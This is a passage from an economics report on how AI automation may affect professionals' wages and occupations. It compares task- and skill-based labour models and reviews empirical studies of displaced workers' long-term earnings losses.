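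The model treats η as fixed, though an influx of displaced workers into manual jobs would probably lower it. If the influx lowered manual pay by 10 percent, the η of 0.37 calculated earlier for an average professional would fall to 0.33. The firms would then lose more sales for every task they automated.

In an extension of the model, wages in the sector fall as automation spreads, which makes further automation less profitable. Each firm still bears only a fraction of the sales lost when it automates, so excessive automation continues unless wages fall close to the price of AI. But the baseline model assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Excessive automation would be a smaller problem if they spent some, and especially if they spent most of what they saved by automating.

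### The parameters behind the disagreement

The models produce different results largely because they assume different values for a few quantities that researchers could measure.

| Quantity | What the models assume | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand for manual labour | 1 in the basic calculation above | Compare pay in places that received many new manual workers with pay in similar places that did not |
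| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 in Kording and Marinescu's baseline | Track how much customers switch from in-person to virtual services when the virtual ones get cheaper |
| Ability to change occupation | Complete in Kording and Marinescu's model; none in the two models with fixed types | Follow displaced workers for several years and record which occupations they enter |
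| Growth of AI and physical capital | Both fixed in the baseline; AI doubles every 6 or 24 months in other runs | Use data on computing power and on investment in buildings and equipment |
| Share of lost pay recovered (η) | 0.3 in the example from *The AI Layoff Trap* | Compare displaced workers' later income, including benefits, with that of similar workers who kept their jobs |
| Spending by owners | None on the sector's products in the same paper's baseline | Use household surveys that record both income from capital and spending |

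Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute between labour and capital, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles an intelligence input. The analogy is loose for choices such as whether to see a doctor online or visit a clinic.

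A direct estimate would compare changes in relative prices with changes in relative use. If the price of online appointments fell by 10 percent relative to clinic visits, and the number of online appointments rose by 6 percent relative to clinic visits, the elasticity would be about 0.6, and clinics' share of total spending would rise. If the elasticity were above 1, clinics' share would fall. Researchers would need estimates for many services, and would have to separate the effect of price from that of quality, since people may switch to an online service because it has improved.

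The elasticity may also change as AI improves. A customer who won't accept a chatbot in place of a tutor today might accept a better chatbot in a few years. An elasticity estimated from small price changes could therefore understate how much customers would switch after a large price change.

The elasticity of demand for manual labour is hard to estimate because people tend to move to places where employers are already hiring. An inflow of workers can then coincide with rising pay without having caused it. Researchers need inflows that happened for reasons unrelated to local demand for manual work, such as the closure of a large employer in another industry. Even those inflows would probably add much less to the local manual workforce than the 11 percent considered here.

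Mobility probably matters most for the displaced workers themselves. If they can move freely into manual work, their pay rises or falls with manual pay, and existing manual workers share the losses from crowding. Displaced workers who can't move at all bear the losses themselves, and manual pay is protected. Most workers are somewhere in between. A developer, for example, could start as a construction labourer next month but would need years to become an electrician. Models with many occupations and measured skills can represent those differences.

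## Models estimated from workers' skills and job moves

Workers can change sectors freely in Kording and Marinescu's two-sector model, but not at all in the models with fixed worker types. In three newer models, how hard a move is depends on the skills the two occupations need. For example, a developer can become a data analyst fairly easily but has to start almost from scratch as a roofer.

All three models start with O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the skills it requires. They use past wages and job choices to estimate how well people carry their skills from one occupation to another. In the simulations, AI takes over or changes some tasks, workers reconsider their occupations, and wages adjust until each occupation has as many workers as employers want to hire.

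All three models leave out unemployment. Workers in them leave an occupation only when another becomes more attractive, so a developer can always keep developing software at the new, lower wage. In reality, a developer who has lost a job must first find an employer, so the models probably understate the losses from displacement.

### Skill distance between occupations

In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) describes each of 306 occupations by its shares of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. The three shares add up to 1, and the distance between two occupations is small when their shares are similar. To measure exposure, Fan asked ChatGPT whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human intervention. This test is stricter than Mouchel and colleagues' definition, under which AI only has to halve the time a task takes.

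| Occupation | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal | Share of tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Electrical engineers | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 71% |
| Chief executives | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Textile machine operators | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 2% |

AI exposure is concentrated in a group of similar occupations that rely heavily on cognitive skills. A data analyst could move into financial analysis or market research without much retraining, but those jobs are also exposed to AI. Fan suggests management as a better option because it is less exposed. The table's three skills describe work only coarsely. Economists and chief executives have similar skill shares, but few economists could get a job running a company.

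Fan estimates how readily people move from the effects of earlier automation by robots, machinery and ordinary software. He follows the same people in the same occupations and finds that by 2019 pay had fallen by about 45 percent in fully exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones. The fall appears to be only about 26 percent when he doesn't follow individuals, because the less productive workers had left. He then compares the wage changes with changes in employment between 1980 and 2000.

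The result is an elasticity of substitution between occupations, which is roughly the percentage by which one occupation's number of workers rises relative to another's when its relative pay rises by 1 percent. Assuming the same elasticity for every pair of occupations gives 3.12. Letting it vary with skill distance gives only 1.10 between occupations that rely on different skills, but 4.8 among cognitive occupations, 4.4 among interpersonal ones and 2.1 among manual ones.

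Cognitive workers can therefore change jobs easily as long as they stay in cognitive work.

### How much of the shock reaches wages

When demand for an occupation falls, some people leave, and their departure limits the fall in pay for those who stay. The share of the shock that passes into wages is

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \lambda}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of labour demand, which Fan sets at 1.34, and $\lambda$ measures how readily workers move in response to a particular pattern of shocks. A pass-through of 50 percent means relative pay changes by half as much as it would if nobody could move.

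In an economy with two cognitive and two manual occupations of equal size, if demand shifts from one cognitive occupation to the other, $\lambda$ is 4.8 and the pass-through is 1.34 / 6.14, or 22 percent. If demand shifts from both cognitive occupations to the manual ones, $\lambda$ is 1.10 and the pass-through is 55 percent. A shock that would cut relative pay by 20 percent if no workers changed occupation therefore cuts it by about 4 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

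Fan finds that 20 to 50 percent of a demand shock passes into wages, depending on which of the 306 occupations it hits. With a single elasticity, the figure would be 30 percent for every occupation. For AI, the pass-through is about 35 percent in the most exposed occupations and 40 to 45 percent in the least exposed.

Pay in the least exposed occupations rises relative to pay elsewhere. This benefits the people already in those jobs, because displaced cognitive workers can't easily move in and push pay back down.

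These are changes in relative pay. Fan leaves out any productivity gain that raises all wages together, so a worker whose relative pay falls by 10 percent could still earn more than before. He also assumes that people with a talent for an occupation find the work easier, not that they produce more. In a version of the model where they produce more, 60 to 65 percent of the shock reaches wages in the occupations most exposed to earlier automation, so the main estimates may be too low.

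A model by Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique also predicts how workers and wages respond to new technology, according to IZA's *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025). Fan points out that in their model some occupations are easier to enter than others only because of their size, not because of the skills they need.

### How much moving helps

Fan estimates that workers heavily exposed to earlier automation recovered only 20 percent of their wage losses by changing occupation. Cognitive workers exposed to AI would recover somewhat more, about 27 percent, because their skills transfer more easily. If an occupation's relative pay fell by 33 percent, its workers would lose about 25 percent on average, including those who moved to other occupations.

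Fan sets the size of that fall by assuming that a given level of exposure to AI affects pay as much as the same level of exposure to automation had by 2010. The 27 percent is an average over everyone who started in the occupation, including those who never leave, so it does not measure what a developer would earn as an electrician.

Job moves offset less of workers' wage losses when automation spreads faster. In a version of the model that follows workers year by year, automation spread gradually from 1985. Changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand, and job moves offset roughly half of the wage losses. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, changes in employment would at first absorb less than a third of the shift, and job moves would offset only about a third of the losses during the transition.

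The year-by-year figures look better than the 20 and 27 percent because workers in this version of the model draw new aptitudes every year. Someone who was a poor fit for sales last year may be a good fit this year. Real aptitudes last longer, so the drop from a half to a third is more informative than either number alone.

### When AI makes tasks easier

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI can change a task. Automation takes the task away from people, and augmentation lets everyone do it faster. Simplification lowers the skill it requires, which helps less skilled workers most.

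In their model, workers have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. A worker whose skill falls short of what a task needs is less productive at it by the factor

$$e^{-0.044\,\times\,\text{gap}^2}$$

where the gap is measured on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. A gap of one step costs 4 percent of productivity and a gap of two steps costs 16 percent. Suppose a task needs verbal skill at level 5 and AI lowers the requirement to 4. A worker at level 3 becomes about 14 percent more productive at the task, while a worker at level 5 gains nothing. The less skilled worker can now compete for jobs that used to be out of reach.

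Althoff and Reichardt estimate the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and recorded their test scores, jobs and wages. They asked several language models how AI would change each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about 25 percent of their time on average and can take over 22 percent of tasks. When a skill requirement changes, it most often falls by one step.

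Average wages rise by 28 percent in that scenario. Augmentation adds 22 percent and automation 8 percent. Simplification subtracts 3 percent because people build skills by doing tasks slightly too hard for them, and AI leaves fewer such tasks.

Simplification does, however, account for the fall in inequality. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario, 24 percent in the moderate one and 33 percent in the rapid one. With only automation and augmentation, inequality would rise slightly.

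All five kinds of skill become less valuable, verbal skill the most and manual and mathematical skill the least. Among college subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value relative to engineering, mechanics and architecture. But these differences are small compared with the overall gain. Each extra step of verbal skill reduces a new worker's lifetime gain by about 0.8 percentage points, while the average gain, which includes the benefit of lower inequality, is 37 percent.

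### What happens to people in high-paid work

In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, pay at the 99th percentile barely changes, while pay at most other percentiles rises. Simplification lets more people do highly skilled work, which lowers the price of that work and offsets most of what its current workers gain from AI. The comparison is between positions in the wage distribution before and after AI and does not follow particular people.

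For people already working when AI arrives, Althoff and Reichardt estimate gains worth 15 to 45 percent of lifetime wages, after accounting for the cost of changing occupation. Gains vary most among older workers, because some happen to have skills that stay useful while others have little time left to learn new ones. No one loses when the model includes augmentation, but without it the average gain is 11 percent and a small group of workers end up worse off.

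Some people in the model also move in the opposite direction from the displaced developer. Architecture, engineering and science have the largest increases in their share of employment and the largest falls in average pay. Cleaning and building maintenance lose workers, and average pay rises most there, probably because some people leave for jobs that AI has made easier. Total pay in construction rises by about 50 percent. Crowding in manual work is therefore much less of a problem than in a model where displaced professionals only move down.

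Even so, a 28 percent rise in pay in the new occupation would not make up most professionals' losses if they had to move. With no newcomer shortfall, a professional on average pay who took a manual job with average pay would still earn 40 percent less than before, and a developer who became a construction labourer would earn 55 percent less. A payroll clerk who became a labourer would earn about 11 percent more. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, professionals avoid such losses because most never need to take a manual job.

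There is some evidence that simplification is happening. Althoff and Reichardt find that, since 2022, job advertisements have required less specialised expertise in the occupations where they expect AI to simplify tasks most. But the advertisements do not show whether less skilled applicants are getting those jobs, or what they earn.

The 28 percent average gain is much less certain because it assumes that everyone uses AI at no cost and that competition makes employers pass the extra productivity on to workers. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which they put at about a quarter of a worker's output, the average gain shrinks to 0.3 percent, though the ratio of high to low pay still falls by 15 percent. They infer that cost from how many people used AI at work in 2024. It has probably fallen since, so the average gain in the moderate scenario may be between 0.3 and 28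 percent.

### Why an occupation's average can mislead

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, ask how AI affects different people in the same occupation. They group about 19,000 tasks into 38 kinds, and each worker is better at some kinds than others. When AI takes over one kind, the worker spends more time on the job's other tasks. Freund and Mann call this change job transformation.

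If a worker spends a fraction $a$ of the week on the task that AI takes over, the change in the logarithm of pay is

$$\Delta \ln w = \text{change common to the occupation} + a \times (\text{skill in remaining tasks} - \text{skill in automated task})$$

with skills also in logarithms. Suppose lawyers spend 20 percent of their time processing documents, and AI takes this over. A lawyer who was 50 percent more productive than average at documents, and average at everything else, loses about 8 percent relative to the average lawyer. A lawyer who was average at documents but 50 percent more productive at everything else gains about 8 percent. Both have the same AI exposure.

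No survey records how good people are at 38 kinds of task, so Freund and Mann infer it from wages and job choices. For example, software engineers mostly code, while economists code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code. Once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates how well they write. If someone has only been an economist, they were probably not good enough at coding to do better as an engineer.

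In the 2025 results, AI mainly takes over information processing, which is common in office and administrative work. People who chose office jobs because they were good at processing records leave for their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at coordinating or dealing with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers whose weakness at processing records used to keep them out.

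An invented office of ten people shows what this does to the average.

| Group | People | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record specialists who leave | 4 | $30 | $24 in another occupation |
| Coordinators who stay | 6 | $30 | $33 |
| Newcomers | 4 | $27 in another occupation | $33 |

Average pay in the office rises by 10 percent, from $30 to $33, but the ten people who originally worked there now average $29.40, and four of them have lost a fifth of their pay. If the specialists had stayed, they would have earned $22 and the office average would have fallen to $28.60. The $4.40 difference between that and the actual average of $33 comes entirely from replacing them with people who suit the changed job better. Freund and Mann find this pattern in the most exposed occupations, where average pay rises mainly because different people do the work.

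The wage gap R between the office job and any manual job would increase too, as if office work had become more valuable to everyone who did it.

### Workers who stay and lose

The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so pay in an occupation does not fall when more people enter it. Freund and Mann (2026) remove that assumption in their revision, which changes some findings. Moderate exposure to AI now raises pay on average because AI takes over tasks workers were not especially good at, while high exposure lowers it because AI takes over the tasks they were best at.

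Many of the workers who lose in the new version stay in their occupations. Freund and Mann call them "trapped", because AI lowers what they could earn both in their own occupation and in the ones they would most likely move to. Someone who is good at processing records, for example, would use that skill in most of the jobs they might consider. These workers are trapped even though the model has no retraining costs, licences or other barriers to changing occupation.

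It is less clear whether people who stay in highly exposed occupations lose more than people who leave them. The main part of Freund and Mann's June 2026 presentation shows the largest losses among those who stay, but a supplementary slide shows the largest losses among those who leave. In the 2025 version, the record specialists also leave.

### Where the three models disagree

| | Fan | Althoff and Reichardt | Freund and Mann, 2026 version |
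|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Cuts demand for exposed occupations | Automates, speeds up and simplifies tasks | Automates part of each exposed task |
| Productivity gain | Left out | Saves 25% of working time; automated tasks cost 27% less | Only just enough to make automation worthwhile |
| Workers' skills | Three broad kinds | Five kinds, which workers can build up | 38 kinds, fixed for life |
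| Change in average pay | Not estimated | +28%, or +0.3% with adoption costs | Between about −1% and +3% at each wage level |
| Who does worst | Workers whose nearby occupations are also exposed | The highest paid, who gain least | People whose best skills AI replaces |

The estimates of average pay differ mostly because only Althoff and Reichardt's model includes augmentation, which accounts for 22 of the 28 points in their moderate scenario. Without it, their average gain would be roughly 5 percent, near the top of Freund and Mann's range.

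Workers can be trapped even when average gains are large. If augmentation raised everyone's pay by 22 percent, Fan's cognitive worker with a 25 percent relative loss would be about 9 percent worse off than before AI, while a worker with a 15 percent relative loss would be slightly better off. Whether displaced professionals end up worse off than before AI therefore depends heavily on how much AI raises the productivity of work that people still do, and on whether employers pay them for the increase.

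The models also differ in whose pay they describe. Althoff and Reichardt's 28 percent comes from comparing two long-run economies, and everyone in the later one has spent their whole career with AI, so the average excludes a developer who is 55 today. Fan's fast scenario is closer to that developer's situation because it covers people caught in the transition.

Changing occupation also has a low cost in Althoff and Reichardt's model, equivalent to 29 percent of one year's pay whichever occupations are involved, although a poor match of skills lowers the new wage as well. The earlier calculation for a developer who becomes an electrician assumed a higher cost of six months without pay, plus training costs.

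The only result about skills that the models share is that manual ability holds its value comparatively well. Social skills become more valuable in Freund and Mann's model, because AI takes over information processing and leaves people more time for one another, but less valuable in Althoff and Reichardt's, because AI also helps people with weak social skills do the tasks that need them. The two models therefore have opposite implications for a displaced manager who is counting on social skills in a new occupation.

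### What the estimates cannot yet test

The evidence on job moves predates generative AI. Fan's estimate of how hard it is to move between kinds of skill relies mainly on men in manual occupations, whom earlier automation affected most. The displaced developer would move the other way, from cognitive to manual work, which may not be equally hard. A machine operator might lack the schooling for a clerical job, while the developer might lack the strength or licence for construction.

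The measures of what AI can do are also uncertain. Althoff and Reichardt obtained theirs from models such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. If those models underestimated how much cognitive work AI could take over entirely, the simulations give too much weight to augmentation and too little to automation. All three simulations are about generative AI, so they also don't account for manual work that cheaper and more capable robots could automate.

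Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts moves between broad occupational groups better than moves between detailed occupations. They compared how often workers switch between each pair of occupations in the model and in reality. The correlation was 0.56 across 22 broad groups but only 0.20 across detailed occupations. The model is therefore a better guide to whether office workers will move into construction than to whether they will become electricians or labourers. That distinction matters for pay, because a developer's wage gap is 2.07 for electricians and 2.85 for labourers.

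## What displaced workers earned afterwards: surveys and earnings records

The skill-based models leave out unemployment, and none of them estimates what a developer would earn as an electrician. Surveys and earnings records cover people who actually lost their jobs. Many of these people had large pay losses that lasted many years, especially if they changed occupation, although a typical move was probably a much smaller step down than one from software to construction.

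### The January 2026 survey

The government surveys displaced workers through extra questions in the Current Population Survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million long-tenured workers lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025. That is 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less than three years.

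About 44 percent of the long-tenured workers said their employer had abolished their position or shift. A developer replaced by AI would probably give the same answer.

By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the long-tenured workers had jobs again. Another 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work. The share with jobs was almost the same as two years earlier.

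Workers displaced from cognitive and manual occupations were about equally likely to have found work. The share with jobs was 65.3 percent for management and professional workers, 67.4 percent for construction, maintenance and natural resources workers, and 69.2 percent for sales and office workers, rates the Bureau describes as little different from each other. However, the share of displaced workers from professional occupations who were unemployed rose to 20.4 percent.

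These figures classify people by the job they lost. A former developer who now works as a roofer counts as a professional who found work, just like one who moved to another software company. Equal reemployment rates therefore don't mean that professionals kept their old pay or stayed in professional work.

About 1.9 million long-tenured workers had lost full-time jobs as employees and were working again, 1.6 million of them as full-time employees. Among those full-time employees who reported their old pay, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey two years earlier.

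If the people who didn't report their old pay did as well as those who did, roughly 0.8 million of the 3.3 million, or about a quarter, had moved from one full-time job to another without a pay cut. The rest include people who earned less, people without jobs and people who worked part-time in their old or new job.

### What the survey misses

The survey relies on people's memory of what they earned up to three years earlier. The Bureau also doesn't mention adjusting for inflation in its summary. If it compares unadjusted earnings, someone who earned $100,000 in 2023 and the same amount in 2026 counts as having recovered, even though the money buys less.

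A bigger weakness is that the survey can't show what people would have earned if they had kept their jobs. Suppose a worker who earned $6,000 a quarter loses the job and later earns $5,000. The survey shows a loss of $1,000, but if similar workers who kept their jobs now earn $6,500, the real loss is $1,500.

Pay just before a job loss can also be a misleading starting point, because earnings often start to fall before the job ends, for example when a struggling employer puts people on temporary layoff. Comparing later earnings with that reduced pay understates the loss.

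Earnings records solve most of these problems. American employers report each employee's pay to their state every quarter so that the state can calculate unemployment insurance taxes and benefits. Researchers can use these reports to follow displaced workers for years before and after a job loss and compare them with similar people who stayed in work.

### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

The best-known study of this kind, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), uses the records of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986. The 1992 version compares 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in both groups had worked for their employer since at least 1974, and most of those who left were in their thirties or forties.

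The records don't show why someone left, so Jacobson and colleagues focus on mass layoffs, in which the employer's workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent from its peak in the late 1970s. People who left such employers were unlikely to have quit or been fired for poor performance.

They estimate the loss with an equation for each worker's quarterly earnings:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta x_{it} + \sum_k \delta_k D^k_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

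Here $y_{it}$ is what worker $i$ earned in quarter $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures permanent differences between workers, $\gamma_t$ captures changes that affect everyone's pay, and $x_{it}$ covers age and sex. $D^k_{it}$ equals 1 if the worker left the job $k$ quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, with negative values of $k$ for the quarters before the job ended. Each $\delta_k$ is the average gap between actual and expected earnings $k$ quarters after the job loss, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of earnings that the equation doesn't explain.

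Displaced workers' earnings began to fall below the expected level about three years before they lost their jobs. In their last quarter on the job, they earned about $1,000 less than expected. Six years after the job loss, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a shortfall equal to 25 percent of their old earnings, and there was little sign of recovery after the third year. The estimated loss would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if only one year of earlier earnings had been available for comparison.

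The size of the loss depended heavily on the type of new job. The next table shows losses six years after workers lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

| Old job | New job in the same industry | New job in a different industry, same sector | New job in the other sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Outside manufacturing | 18% | 22% | 34% |

The 34 percent figure is imprecise because few people moved into manufacturing. Even so, people who changed sector lost far more than those who didn't, while changing industry within a sector made little difference.

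A weak economy explains only part of the lost earnings. Pittsburgh was in a much deeper slump than Philadelphia, and its displaced workers lost about $700 more per quarter. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

After five years, workers displaced from finance and services were losing about $2,530 a year, compared with $11,200 for those displaced from primary metals. That may be encouraging for office workers, although finance and services include many kinds of job.

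### Washington State after 2008

Most states' records give earnings but not hours, so researchers can't use them to tell whether earnings fell because of lower hourly pay or fewer hours. Washington State collects both. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses its records to study people who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, during and just after the Great Recession.

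In the 2019 version of the paper, Lachowska and colleagues compare 2,690 displaced workers with 13,290 who stayed with the same employer through 2014. Workers in both groups had been with their employer for at least six years and had claimed unemployment benefit at some point, so those who stayed had also experienced some insecurity.

Five years after losing their jobs, displaced workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours. After five years, fewer hours accounted for only about 30 percent of the loss, and lower hourly pay accounted for the other 70 percent. Most people who stayed in the workforce had found enough hours again, but at lower pay.

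Some employers pay all their staff more than others do, but moves to lower-paying employers explain only 17 percent of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay. Seventy percent of displaced workers moved to employers that were at least as generous as their old ones, and they still took substantial pay cuts.

More than half of the fall in pay came from losing a good match, meaning a job in which the person was worth more to that employer than to others. A developer could lose this part of their pay even by moving to another software company. A developer who becomes an electrician also loses pay from changing occupation.

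The Pennsylvania and Washington estimates leave out people who went a whole calendar year without earnings in the state. Some of them had retired, moved away or become self-employed, but others couldn't find work and lost much more than 16 or 25 percent.

### How much of the loss comes from changing occupation

State records generally don't include occupation, so they can't show whether a worker changed industry, occupation or both. Huckfeldt uses the displaced worker surveys from 1984 to 2018 instead. His sample has 24,920 people who lost full-time jobs and were working full-time again, and he adjusts their pay for inflation.

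Between 45 and 67 percent of them had changed occupation, depending on how finely he divides occupations. Changing occupation was costly only for people who moved to a lower-paying one. The figures below are for his reference group, white male college graduates displaced outside a recession.

| New occupation | Share of the group | Fall in weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 48% | 5% |
| Higher-paying | 25% | 4% |
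| Lower-paying | 27% | 17% |

Earnings in this group fell by about 8 percent on average. About a quarter of the group moved to lower-paying occupations, and they suffered nearly 60 percent of the total loss. If everyone had lost only as much as those who stayed in their occupation, the average fall would have been about 5 percent, so changing occupation accounts for roughly two-fifths of the group's loss.

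The share grows over time because people who stay in their occupation recover. Huckfeldt follows people for ten years, using 1968 to 1997 data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. The losses are relative to people who hadn't lost a job in the previous ten years.

| Time since job loss | Same occupation | Different occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings, year of job loss | −21% | −42% |
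| Hourly pay, one year later | −7% | −18% |
| Hourly pay, ten years later | Close to zero | About −10% |

A lower-paying job was usually not temporary. People who had lost their jobs more than two years before the survey were about as likely to be in a lower-paying occupation as people who had lost theirs more recently. In the reference group, those who moved down more than two years earlier earned about 14 percent less than before if they had lost their job in normal times, and about 24 percent less if they had lost it in a recession.

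These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of changing occupation. Forsythe (2018) finds that displaced workers who moved to lower-ranked occupations had tended to earn less than their colleagues even before they lost their jobs, so some might have fallen behind anyway. Nearly a third of displaced workers in her study moved to higher-ranked occupations.

Huckfeldt's results also seem to conflict with those from Pennsylvania, where people who found new jobs in the same industry were still 18 to 20 percent behind after six years. This is probably because the groups differ. The Pennsylvania workers had all spent at least six years with one employer and so had more to lose, and some of those who stayed in their industry must have changed occupation. An accountant at a steel company who becomes a clerk at another, for example, has stayed in the industry but moved to a lower-paid occupation.

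Long-serving professionals may therefore not fully recover their earnings within a few years, even if they find another job in the same occupation.

### When technology changes the old occupation

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) ask why people leave their occupation after losing a job. They measure technological change in each occupation by how much the share of online job advertisements requiring computer or software skills grew between 2007 and 2017. The share grew most in cognitive occupations, such as architecture, engineering and business.

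Braxton and Taska then look at what happened to 6,742 people in the displaced worker surveys. They compare occupations using the standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations typically differ from the average. Workers whose old occupation had software requirements that grew by one standard deviation more lost about 3.4 percent more of their earnings and were 14.6 percentage points more likely to end up in a lower-paying occupation. About a third of the whole sample ended up in one, so an increase of that size would raise the share to nearly half.

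Their explanation is that vacancies in the old occupation now require skills that the displaced worker never had to learn. An architect who has drawn by hand for twenty years can keep doing so for an employer who values the work, but may struggle to get hired elsewhere once every advertised job requires design software. Nearly 80 percent of people who switched out of the fastest-changing occupations moved to work with lower computer requirements, compared with about 30 percent of those who switched out of the slowest-changing ones.

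Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. Workers who lost jobs in fast-changing occupations had to accept worse-paid work, but they didn't stay unemployed longer than others, and job loss was no more common in those occupations.

Average pay rose faster in the occupations that changed most, so wage statistics would not have shown that the people who lost jobs there did worse. The developer could face the same problem if software companies keep hiring, but only people skilled at directing AI systems. Average pay for developers could then rise while those without that skill have to leave.

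AI could also remove most of the vacancies, a case that Braxton and Taska's data mostly don't cover. Displaced workers might be able to learn a newly required skill and return to their old occupation, but not if hiring there has fallen sharply.

### Swedish workers in occupations that later declined

*Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) follows people who worked in an occupation before it shrank and adds up what they earned over the next 28 years. Studies of displaced workers start with people who have already lost a job, but this one includes people whether or not they ever lost one.

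To identify declining occupations, Edin and colleagues compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of an American government handbook that describes hundreds of occupations. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25 percent, as it did for typists, drafters, telephone operators, welders and butchers. They matched the declining occupations to Swedish census data from 1985 and found that 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in them.

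The study follows its main sample, people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, through tax and employment records until 2013. It compares people of the same sex, age, education, region and earlier pay. Over the 28 years, people in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total than similar people in other occupations, a loss of about 1.4 years' pay. They earned about 2 percent less than similar people in similar occupations and industries, a loss of about seven months' pay.

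The lowest-paid third of workers within each occupation lost more, between 8 and 11 percent. Because workers are compared with others in the same occupation, this group could include poorly paid drafters as well as poorly paid welders. They probably lost more because less successful workers find it harder to get hired in a new occupation and tend to move only when forced to. *Job Displacement Scars over the Earnings Distribution* (Leenders, 2023) also finds, in German records, that low earners lose the largest share of their pay after losing a job.

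The estimates compare workers in declining occupations with workers whose occupations did not decline, who probably gained from new technology. Compared with what they would have earned without the technology, workers in declining occupations may have lost less than 2 to 5 percent. Median real wages in Sweden were also rising by about 1.8 percent a year, so most of these workers probably still became better off over time.

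Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping unemployed people back into work, including retraining, but these probably don't fully explain why average losses there were modest. Edin and colleagues report similarly modest average losses in American data, though the American estimates are less precise.

### Why gradual decline costs less than sudden job loss

The average earnings losses of 2 to 5 percent in Sweden and 25 percent in Pennsylvania differ partly because they cover different groups. The Pennsylvania figure covers only people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish figure covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including those who kept their jobs until retirement. If a quarter of the people in an occupation lost 20 percent of their earnings and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 5 percent.

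Fewer people also have to lose their jobs when an occupation declines slowly. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent over 32 years loses less than 1 percent of its jobs a year. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers can shrink the occupation by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing anyone. If the same decline took three years, the occupation would lose about 9 percent of its jobs a year, and most of the reduction would have to come from people leaving early or losing their jobs.

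People in a slowly declining occupation can also look for other work while they still have a salary, and wait for a job that uses their skills. Someone who has just lost a job often has to take what is available. Written notice of a layoff doesn't seem to give people enough time to overcome this disadvantage. In the January 2026 survey, about 45 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had received written notice, and they were no more likely to have found work than those who hadn't.

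Gradual decline also means that fewer people with the same skills are looking for work at once. The economist Bana compares Americans displaced from different occupations in the same state and year. Those whose occupation was shrinking in that state stayed jobless longer and earned less once they found work.

A rapid fall in demand for developers would combine sudden job loss with a shrinking occupation. The Swedish results are therefore a reasonable guide only if AI spreads slowly enough for most of the decline in jobs to come from retirement and lower hiring. If employers dismiss many developers within a few years, the losses in Pennsylvania and Washington are more relevant, and may understate what developers would lose.

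A recession would increase displaced workers' earnings losses. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) cites Davis and von Wachter's finding that men displaced when unemployment was above 8 percent lost twice as much as men displaced when it was below 6 percent.

### A range for the newcomer shortfall

None of these studies measures the newcomer shortfall, $p$, directly. They measure the share of earlier or expected pay that a worker has lost, which also depends on the wage gap between the two occupations. If $L$ is that share and pay in the destination occupation hasn't changed, the break-even formula gives

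$$p = 1 - R\,(1-L)$$

In Huckfeldt's surveys, moves up and moves down are about equally common, so the average wage gap for people who change occupation is probably close to 1. By this rough estimate, most of their loss of hourly pay is newcomer shortfall, about 18 percent after one year and 10 percent after ten.

The Pennsylvania workers who left manufacturing were 38 percent behind after six years. If jobs in their new sector paid 20 percent less on average than their old ones, R would be 1.25 and the remaining shortfall about 22 percent. If the new jobs paid 30 percent less, the shortfall would be about 11 percent. The true gap in average pay for these workers is unknown, and some of the 38 percent may come from shorter hours.

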